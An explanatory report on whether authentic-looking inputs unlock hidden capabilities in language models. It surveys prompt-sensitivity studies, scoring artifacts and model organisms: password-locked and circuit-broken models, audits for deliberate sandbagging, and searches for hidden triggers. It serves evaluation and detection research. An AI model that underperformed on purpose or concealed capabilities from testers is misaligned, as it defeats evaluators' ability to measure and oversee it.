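# Do Authentic-Looking Inputs Activate Hidden Capabilities in Language Models?

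## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers use tests to measure what these models can do. Some users and writers believe that a model shows capabilities when its input looks genuine (a real person, real stakes, real use) that it does not show when the input looks ordinary or test-like. For example, *When "Just Talk to Me" Becomes a Prompt*, an essay posted as a preprint, says that emotional cadence, metaphor and rhythm activate "higher-order responses" in the model. If this view is right, test scores understate what models can do for the people who use them, including those who want to do harm.

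A model might get a hard question about a cracked pressure vessel wrong when it is written as a test item but right when an engineer asks it. The test item might read, "Question 14. A steel vessel with the dimensions below has a 3 mm surface crack. Will it survive 10,000 more pressure cycles? (A) Yes (B) No." The engineer might write, "We found a 3 mm crack in one of our vessels this morning and the plant wants it running again tonight. Dimensions below. Will it last another 10,000 cycles? I'm scared of getting this wrong." The engineer's situation may have brought out a skill that the model didn't use on the test item. But the different results could also come from the messages' tone, layout or answer options, or from chance, since the model might answer either message differently on a second try.

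### Prompts, samples and scores

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It often opens with a system message, where an application's developer sets out the model's role and instructions, usually hidden from the user. Researchers can use this message to make an input seem real or seem like a test. The prompts in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) include one system message that describes the model as "helping a real user in normal operation" and another that warns of possible review by researchers.

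In a text conversation, the model receives only the text, so sincere fear and well-imitated fear are the same input if the words are the same. It is therefore useful to speak of authentic-looking inputs, meaning inputs that have the marks of real use whether or not they come from it. The engineer's message above qualifies even though the engineer is invented.

Models usually choose each next piece of text at random from among the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If a model answers the vessel question correctly 40% of the time, however it is worded, a person who asks each version once has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of seeing the test item fail and the engineer's message succeed, even though the wording makes no difference. Researchers can remove most of the randomness by making the model take its likeliest continuation at every step,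 which they call greedy sampling, but each prompt then yields only one answer, and a small change in wording may change whether that answer is right.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. Scores vary by chance. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly will usually score between 40% and 60%.

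Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. It changes the model itself, while a prompt changes only its input. Both can be used for elicitation, which means any method of getting a model to show a capability it already has.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when given a suitable input. A propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. For example, a model may be able to work through a crack-growth calculation but tend to tell engineers who ask for one to consult a specialist. If rewording the request gets the model to do the calculation, its propensity has changed, but its capability may not have.

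The forum post *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* makes the same distinction between evaluations of capability and evaluations of "propensities and tendencies", and argues that the latter only work if the model believes the situation is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly argues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that a simulated scenario must be realistic enough for behaviour in it to indicate behaviour in similar real situations. This concern drives much of the research on realistic inputs, as well as work on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell test inputs from real use). Because the concern is about what models tend to do, applying the results of this research to what models can do requires further argument.

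Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give an informal account of what it means to have a capability, and say they know of no rigorous one. A system exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. In their example, translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from someone who does not know which prompt would bring it out.

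Both conditions matter for the pressure vessel. If the engineer's message mentions the steel's crack-growth rate and the test item leaves it out, the message supplies information the model would otherwise have to know. A single right answer also doesn't show that the model succeeds on a representative set of inputs. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, recall that early explorations of GPT-4 suggested a range of new abilities, some of which proved narrower in later tests. The model could decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with the same cipher. It also did far worse on shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, which are the common ones on the internet.

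By definition, a model has a capability if at least one reasonable prompt brings it out, so one prompt that works across representative inputs is enough to show that the capability exists. Failed prompts cannot prove that it is absent, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. *The Elicitation Game* tested models that its researchers had trained to hide certain skills until a password appeared. Prompting techniques recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-writing task. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly reported that the models lacked the coding skill.

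Fine-tuning also complicates the term "latent capability". Here it means a capability that a model has but does not show under the usual prompts. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) uses it for useful capabilities that a model's base behaviour does not fully express and that light fine-tuning can surface. This use is looser because fine-tuning may also teach the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether fine-tuning has elicited an existing capability or put back a lost one.

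### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that authentic inputs bring out more from a model may mean any of these:

1. The variation claim: a model's scores vary with the prompt even when the task stays the same.
2. The propensity claim: inputs that look authentic shift what a model tends to do.
3. The unlocking claim: inputs that look authentic open a capability that comparable inputs do not.

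The variation claim is the easiest to support. It requires one set of tasks, two or more wordings, and a gap in scores larger than sampling noise would produce. The gap can be large for reasons other than authenticity. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewriting benchmark questions raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. A careful test also has to establish that the task stayed the same. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test items in the writing styles of many personas and checks that each rewritten item still contains what a reader needs to reach the right answer.

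Evidence for the propensity claim is a change in how often a model does something (refuses, hedges, reports a colleague) between matched inputs that differ in their marks of real use. The behaviour need not have a right answer, and the change need not raise a score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) show the general pattern in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, though they did not study authenticity. They kept the model and the task input fixed, changed only the instruction, and found measurable shifts in the labels the models chose and the evidence they used. They argue that such a shift can be systematic without being an improvement.

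The unlocking claim requires much more evidence. The model must reliably fail a representative set of tasks under a range of ordinary prompts, including control prompts that match the authentic-looking input in length, format and content but lack its marks of real use. It must then reliably succeed on the same tasks under the authentic-looking input, and the advantage must hold when both kinds of prompt are reworded. Even then, the asymmetry applies to half of the claim. "Comparable inputs do not" is a statement of absence, so researchers can make it more probable by testing more controls but can never prove it.

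An improvement is stronger evidence that a model was hiding a capability if the prompt that produced it should not have helped an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team tried to detect models that another team had trained to underperform on purpose. The detecting team tried 16 additions to the system message and gave most weight to those least likely to help an honest model. The most extreme additions told the model to do badly, and a model that improves after reading one of those is very suspicious. Improvement after the engineer's message is not suspicious in this way, because the message is specific, supplies context and makes its purpose clear, all of which might help any model.

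People offer evidence for the weaker claims as support for the unlocking claim because all three can produce the same observation, which is that two prompts got different answers. The person who wrote the prompts remembers meaning one of them, so sincerity is the first explanation that comes to mind. The unlocking claim also has a credible precedent, since prompts do sometimes bring out abilities nobody had looked for. Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting first revealed nearly every major capability of language models, including the better reasoning that comes from asking a model to work step by step. But asking for step-by-step work changed the procedure the model followed, and whether the request looked real played no part.

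### Tests, near-tests and user reports

Searches of preprints, web pages and forum posts up to October 2026 found no published study that tests the unlocking claim directly. They did not cover AI developers' own reports, which may include such a test.

The nearest thing to one is *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which compared 718 requests that real users had sent to coding assistants with the task descriptions in two standard software-repair benchmarks. About 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, against 6% of the benchmark descriptions, and the real requests left out far more information. The researchers then had a language model rewrite benchmark tasks in the users' style while keeping all the information, and ran four models on both versions. On average, the rewriting did not change performance on bug fixes and lowered it by 1.8 percentage points on new features. None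 of the eight comparisons (four models, two kinds of task) was statistically significant.

Fully realistic requests, which were sparse as well as casual, lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 6.4 points across seven models. Missing information explains much of this drop. Removing the description of what the software should do lowered the score on bug fixes by 8 points. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, and a casual style is only one mark of authenticity. Their requests had no frightened engineer and no stakes. They could also have missed an effect of a point or two. Still, if realistic requests unlocked hidden capabilities, they should have improved the results, and there is no sign of that here.

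In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the engineer's fear. They placed a short first-person sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On grade-school mathematics problems, a fearful opening changed four models' accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.1 points, while paraphrasing the question itself lowered it by 2.2 to 4.1 points. On medical questions, sentences written by graduate students and by a language model gave similar results. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but in no consistent direction. Choosing a suitable emotion for each question gave more reliable gains than using any one emotion throughout.

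The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models already scored around 95% and had little room to improve. Zhao and colleagues also tested only single sentences in single exchanges. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) similarly reports accuracy changes under 2% for every category of emotional addition.

It is mostly users who assert the unlocking claim outright, and the experience behind it seems to be common. The forum post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* addresses readers whose chatbot has named itself and said it is grateful for its new identity. *Relational Intelligence Without Consciousness* describes months of exchanges with one model, and its author concedes that it is a single-user case study and not a repeatable experiment.

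*The Third Space Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in its author's six long dialogues with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, responses grew by 340% in length and 1,200% in density of emotional vocabulary. Five other users then tried something similar, in two to five dialogues each. One of them faked the emotion and got superficial replies, which the author took as a sign that authenticity is required. But length and vocabulary measure how a model tends to write, and nobody tested its capabilities with a task that had a right answer. Long emotional messages may simply draw long emotional replies. The user who faked the emotion also knew they were faking, and may well have typed something different as a result. The discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text produced with language models, so the rejection isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

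Riddick's *Emergence Thresholds in Persistent LLM Interactions* is more plainly about capability. It describes 743 days of using ChatGPT in a probate dispute, during which the model's strategic reasoning appeared to grow well beyond that of a fresh session. The full transcripts are not public, and the validation consists of favourable assessments by other chatbots. Riddick explains that the model kept no memory between sessions, so each new prompt had to include the relevant history, documents and earlier decisions. A fresh session without that material would do worse at the same legal work whatever the stakes. A better test of the claim would give the model the same file many times, with the request either as originally written or in a flat, impersonal tone, and have someone mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.

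## How much scores change with ordinary rewording

An authentic-looking input has a special effect only if its results fall outside the range that ordinary rewordings produce. This range is wider for models with greater prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's output or score changes when the wording or format of a prompt changes but the task does not. If a model's score on pressure-vessel questions moves by ten points when someone writes "Q14" instead of "Question 14", an eight-point gain from the engineer's message is within the ordinary range.

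### Changes that should make no difference

Some of the largest reported effects come from formatting. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh (2026) recounts in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Both results are now dated, and the 76-point gap was the most extreme that Sclar and colleagues found, in models that developers have since replaced.

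The order of a prompt's parts can also affect scores. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a study by Guan and colleagues (2025) in which reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the order of worked examples in a prompt often matters more than how many there are.

In tests by Bolton and colleagues (2024), which Alkaeed also summarises, adding irrelevant sentences lowered the performance of two small models by 20% and 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Spelling mistakes had little effect on any of the models.

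Newer models are still sensitive to changes in how a prompt is written. *Brittlebench*, a 2026 benchmark, compares word-level edits, padding, added context and paraphrase. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models (those anyone can download) under word-level edits and added context. Padding the prompt to make it longer affected Claude Opus 4.5 relatively little.

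Some of these changes alter the task itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats two wordings as comparable only if they have the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Relabelling the options from letters to numbers breaks this rule because it changes the answer format, and asking for step-by-step work breaks it because it changes the level of reasoning. Any figure for "prompt sensitivity" therefore depends partly on which changes the researchers allowed.

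### Measuring the variation

Suppose a researcher runs the same questions under n wordings and gets the scores A₁ to Aₙ, with mean Ā. The simplest measure is the spread between the best and worst wording:

spread = max(Aᵢ) − min(Aᵢ)

The spread tends to grow as the researcher tries more wordings. The standard deviation (SD) uses all the scores and does not have this problem:

SD = √[ Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² / (n − 1) ]

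Both measures describe average scores, which can hide what happens to individual questions. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, use two measures of per-item consistency. For a question p, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

sensitivity(p) = rewordings that change the model's answer ÷ all rewordings of p

instability(p) = best result on p − worst result on p

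Instability is 1 if any wording changes whether the model gets the question right, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average each measure over all questions.

Here is a small invented example, with five vessel questions in their original wording and three rewordings.

| Question | Original | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
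| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The spread is 20 points and the SD is 10. Average instability is 40% because the result changes on two of the five questions (3 and 4). Average sensitivity is 20% (3 of the 15 reworded answers), assuming the model gives the same wrong answer to question 5 every time. The original and wording B have the same score, but the model's answers to them differ on two of the five questions.

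The gap is wider if the researcher picks the best and worst wording separately for each question. In the example, it becomes 80% against 40%, although no single wording scored 40%. Some alarming figures were calculated this way. For example, Sadrieh reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat. Each request in their benchmark had its own ten paraphrases, so no single prompt produced the worst score.

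Scores also vary by chance, so studies need to separate that variation from the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this by running one wording with ten random seeds to measure the SD due to sampling, then 30 wordings under greedy sampling to measure the SD due to wording. Which source of variation is larger depends heavily on what is being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research means the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and sampling 34%, so a difference in fluency between two prompts run once each would mostly be noise.

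### Does the marking create the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. The templates, which are the fixed text around a question, varied in their instructions, answer format and way of asking for a response. They could compare two marking methods on five of the benchmarks.

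In the older method, the evaluator scores a multiple-choice question by taking the option the model rates most probable as its choice, without letting it write a reply. For open questions, fixed rules extract an answer from the reply and compare it with the correct one. A model that knows the answer can lose the mark under both procedures because its natural reply doesn't fit the expected form. The alternative is to give a second language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

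The marking method greatly affected the scores of one model, Gemma-2. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, its accuracy under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with an SD of 28 points. Under the language-model judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with an SD of 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this is probably a misprint, since an SD of 0.5 across 12 templates allows a range of at most about 2.5. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

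Marking by rule can also work well when the rules don't reject correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rules accepted different ways of writing the same expression, and the scores were about as steady as they were with the judge.

Language models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked models which of two responses was better, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. One judge's majority preference was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and another's on seven. The sample is small, and comparing two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model on ARC-Challenge, the results barely changed.

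Their evidence on rankings is more mixed. They measured how closely two templates agreed in ranking the models, with 1 meaning identical order and 0 meaning unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the figure rose from 0.30 under rigid marking to 0.92 under the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's main figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.90, but that includes three proprietary models that rigid marking could not score.

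The clinical studies from 2026 still find instability. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues took 200 medical multiple-choice questions and had a language model reword each in ten ways, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or by changing active sentences to passive. To check that the meaning had survived, they used software that tests whether each version implies the other, as well as two language-model judges and a clinician. They gave the 1,761 rewordings that passed to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

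On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and dataset. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Recasting the question and switching to everyday language did the most harm, while expanding abbreviations did little harm.

The other clinical study, by Alkaeed alone, is weaker evidence. It tested five older models on 100 samples and scored replies largely by their similarity to reference answers. The share of valid responses fell by 2 to 6 points after rewording.

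The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measure different things. Hua and colleagues changed the template and looked at average scores, while the larger clinical study changed the question itself and looked at individual answers. Hua and colleagues also report per-question results from human annotators, in which all 12 templates gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of questions. They take this as a sign of stability, but the verdict changed on the other 27%, which is within the clinical study's range. On GPQA Diamond, it changed on 48%. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the clinical models were unusually fragile.

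Average scores can stay the same while individual answers change because the gains and losses cancel, as they do between the original and wording B in the example. Sadrieh found the same pattern in four models. How much a phrasing helped or hurt depended on which example it was applied to. This interaction accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for all of them.

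Rigid marking may still have inflated the clinical figures. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues read the model's choice from the probabilities of the option letters, the method that failed badly for Gemma-2. But they kept the instructions, the option order and the final "Answer:" the same, so the mismatch between reply and format could vary less. They also ran the models in a compressed form. Without compression, instability on one dataset fell from 20% to 12% for one model, though most of the models they rechecked showed a smaller difference.

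Other work finds changes in average scores that rigid marking can't easily explain. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, gave 61 types of prompt to ten models that take images or video as well as text. Accuracy deviated by up to 15% for certain prompts and models. In a manual check of two models' responses, the marking software identified the same answer as a human reader more than 99% of the time.

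The 15% reflects more than ordinary rewording, because one of the prompts tells the model to act as a careless student and another threatens a penalty. Dropping the six best and six worst prompts gives a better estimate. Across the remaining prompts on one image benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 55.5%, compared with 53.5% with the simplest prompt, and the smallest model averaged 43.6%, compared with 50%.

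Scores on open-ended tasks can vary much more. *AlienBench* (2026) had models invent creatures from other planets and had judges score how far the designs departed from life on Earth. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model tested, had mean scores from 5.16 to 7.97 across six short prompts that differed in the verb and in the words for the creature and the planet. The judges didn't use an answer key, so good replies could not lose points for failing to match one. But a different word for "creature" may suggest a different kind of creature, in which case the difference in scores reflects propensity rather than capability.

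For closed questions with fair marking, ordinary rewording usually changes the average score by a few points, but it also changes a sizeable minority of individual answers. So rewording alone, like chance, can turn one of the engineer's wrong answers into a right one. A gain of ten points across hundreds of questions would be much harder to explain by rewording.

### Why a small edit can change an answer

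In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) explain the effect by treating a model as a mathematical function. The model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through a series of layers. The state at the last position, h, determines the probability of each possible next piece of text. Two wordings of the same question produce two states, h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀.

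A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near one point by a straight line. Applied to the logarithm of the probability π of the correct answer y, it gives:

log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y|h₀) · Δh

The gradient, ∇log π, describes how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths, so the change has an approximate upper limit:

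|change in log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(y|h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart, for example, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, so the probability can be multiplied or divided by at most about 1.65. An answer with a 40% chance could end up between 24% and 66%. Rewording would have little effect if the model gave prompts with the same meaning nearly the same state, since Δh would then be almost zero.

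Liu and Chu found that language models move equivalent prompts apart as they process them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between such prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

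The distances for the image classifier and the language model are not quite comparable. The classifier's states were scaled to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The language model's states were not, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Part of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer in later layers.

A high limit also permits a large change without causing one. When Liu and Chu forced the two internal states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although making the states identical would probably bring the outputs closer in almost any model. They also found that, within each model family, models with a higher average limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

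How far an edit moves a model's hidden states gives some idea of how risky the edit is. In one model, typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. Typing errors break words into unfamiliar pieces, while paraphrasing a few words leaves most of the text intact. Reordering words moved the states more than replacing a word with a synonym did.

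In most of the models, the template also explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. This variation doesn't necessarily change the model's choice, because a template that raises the raw scores of all the options equally leaves the choice the same. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covers only the next piece of text, so the result may not apply to large models that reason at length before answering.

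### Do better prompts give steadier results?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report that they do. They took 12,000 instructions and had a language model write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts. A second model answered them, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction they compared the mean score of its 11 versions with the SD, and fitted this line:

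mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores between instructions. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law and suggest that the same features of a prompt's language lead to both good performance and stability.

Part of the link between lower mean scores and larger variation is arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the single failure pulls the mean down to 84.5 and pushes the SD up to 18. Scores also can't go above 100, which leaves little room for variation near the top. The scoring model was instructed to give different scores even to subtly different answers, so some of the measured variation may not matter to a user. Some variants also added vagueness or long irrelevant passages instead of just rewording the instruction.

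Xie and colleagues then tested the idea by rewriting prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions, which were common in the instructions with high and steady scores. The SD fell in all six kinds of task. The mean rose from 77 to 83 for writing code, but it fell from 79 to 73 for creative writing and fell slightly for medical questions. Rewriting a prompt can therefore make its scores both steadier and lower, which is hard to reconcile with a general law.

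The rewriting also added information, and the engineer's message may do the same. In the paper's example, a request to sort a list became a request to use a particular sorting method.

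## Hidden capabilities created by training

Ordinary rewording of a prompt usually changes a model's average score by a few points, but researchers can train a model so that one sentence in the prompt changes it by about forty points. Such a model is a model organism, which researchers deliberately give a known property so that they can test methods for finding it. Model organisms show that a capability can depend on the input in the way the unlocking claim describes, but they don't show whether any ordinary model has a capability triggered by authentic-looking inputs.

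### Locking a capability behind a password

Roger (2023), in *Password-locked models*, proposed training models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. He wanted to find out whether evaluators would still measure those capabilities correctly. Greenblatt and colleagues, with Roger among them, then built larger versions in four steps:

1. They choose a strong model and a much smaller, weak one. They train the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it makes a real attempt at each problem but often fails.
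2. They collect the weak model's answers and pair each with the plain problem.
3. They collect the strong model's answers and pair each with the problem plus a password, placed before and after it.
4. They fine-tune a capable model on both sets of pairs, so that it learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of prompt.

If x is a problem, the training data are:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

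The finished model has the strong model's skill but performs at the weak model's level unless the prompt contains the password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models on four main tasks. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they used the correct answers instead of a strong model's answers.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
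| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

On MATH, the locked model solved roughly 3% of the problems without the password and about 45% with it.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which could easily appear in a sincere request. It worked only because of the training, and other passwords gave nearly the same results. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Be careful when reading these questions," so the model learned to respond to one particular sentence and ignore similar ones.

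Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on MATH by trying other prompts. Only the password and near-exact copies of it raised the model's score. Worked examples, paraphrases of the password, telling the model that it was a powerful AI, and two common jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) did not. This matches the pattern in the unlocking claim, except that the trigger is a password rather than an input's authenticity.

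The trigger can also be the language and format of the input instead of a phrase. In another version, the model learned to give strong answers to problems in English and weak ones to problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Someone could presumably train a model the same way to do well only on messages that look like a real user wrote them.

### What a few good answers recover

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on good answers to ordinary prompts. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns very little from a one-letter answer.

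The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many answers they trained on. An evaluator with only mediocre demonstrations would therefore underestimate such a model.

Unlocking also spread to problems that the demonstrations didn't cover. On MATH, training on one branch of mathematics fully restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on either one improved performance on the other. On MMLU, the benefit varied by subject. Unlocking carried over even when each subject had its own password.

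Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer well without a password. If the locked model has learned a general difference between answering well and answering badly, each password may only select between the two, and fine-tuning on a few algebra problems can change the default for geometry as well. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that correct answers in general remain more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject. Models with separate passwords were also locked less effectively. They scored higher without the password and lower with it, so there was less performance to recover.

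In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers also raised the score slightly, though much less than fine-tuning on good demonstrations did. Retraining of almost any kind may therefore recover a little of the hidden capability.

### Where reinforcement learning fails

An evaluator without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. One of the two methods that worked best for Greenblatt and colleagues was expert iteration. The locked model answers 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and they repeat the process 50 times.

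Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining errors when the weak model was good enough. It did worse on MATH with Pythia-1B as the weak model. A model that solves 3% of problems gets about 19 of 640 right, so around 45 of the 64 answers it trains on in the first round are wrong. When the researchers replaced the weak model with a program that produced random text, the method failed because the locked model had essentially no good answers to learn from.

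In one of his earlier experiments, Roger designed a task where models would not produce the right answers without a password. He trained small models to add strings of one-digit numbers. They added six or fewer numbers correctly, but when there were seven to ten and no password, they left out every number after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely raised their accuracy in any of four runs. Roger thought that more training might solve this task, but was confident that somebody could build a similar one that reinforcement learning would fail to learn. Reinforcement learning did work for writing favourable product reviews, where the models often settled on generic praise such as "excellent product".

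### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compares password-locked models with circuit-broken ones. Password-locking trains a model to copy bad answers when the password is missing. Circuit breaking trains the model's hidden states, pushing them away from those that would lead to a good answer when the password is missing and keeping them as they were when it is present. Circuit breaking makes the skill harder to recover because the model has not simply learned a second, worse way of answering.

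Hofstätter and colleagues tried several ways to recover the hidden capabilities. Prompting included worked examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states as it runs, to push it towards a certain kind of answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked for both kinds of model, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's coding skill.

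Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested both kinds of lock. They used a base version of the Mistral model, which only continues text, and an instruct version, which developers have trained to follow instructions. The results show the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
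|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting did much better than fine-tuning, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. The two studies may be compatible, because Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on a small number of demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock performance on multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their MMLU model to give weak answers even after a worked example. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs on the locked base model when all the weights could change.

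Nearly every attempt to recover the capability from the circuit-broken instruct model failed. Its scores of 25% to 29% are little evidence of recovery, since guessing on four-option questions gives 25% on average. Prefilling left its score in that range but raised the circuit-broken base model's to 61%, so an evaluator who had tested prefilling on only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

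Niyigaba and colleagues also tried their own method. They looked for attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model was underperforming. They then trained only small adjustments to those heads. This brought the four models to 52%, 52%, 57% and 39%, so the locked models had largely kept a skill that ordinary fine-tuning barely recovered.

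A model can also underperform without special training. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted ordinary models to answer wrongly. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Worked examples can therefore reveal a suppressed skill in one model but not in another.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

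Fine-tuning can recover a capability without revealing its trigger. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether programs can find the trigger. In each of its 715 tasks, a program must change a text so that it has a chosen effect on a model but still reads naturally. In 205 tasks, the text must activate a particular feature, a pattern in the model's hidden states that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. In another 500, the program rewrites one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The last ten use models with hidden triggers.

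The basic search method is evolutionary prompt optimisation. The program uses the model's gradients to estimate which single replacement would help most. The replacements are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The program tests the promising ones, keeps the best texts and repeats. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here f(t) is the strength of text t's effect, and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th of the n tokens in t. Unlikely strings of words lower the second term. A larger λ gives more natural text but usually a weaker effect, so the program tries several values. Graham and colleagues also tested two improved versions, in which another language model occasionally rewrites the candidates.

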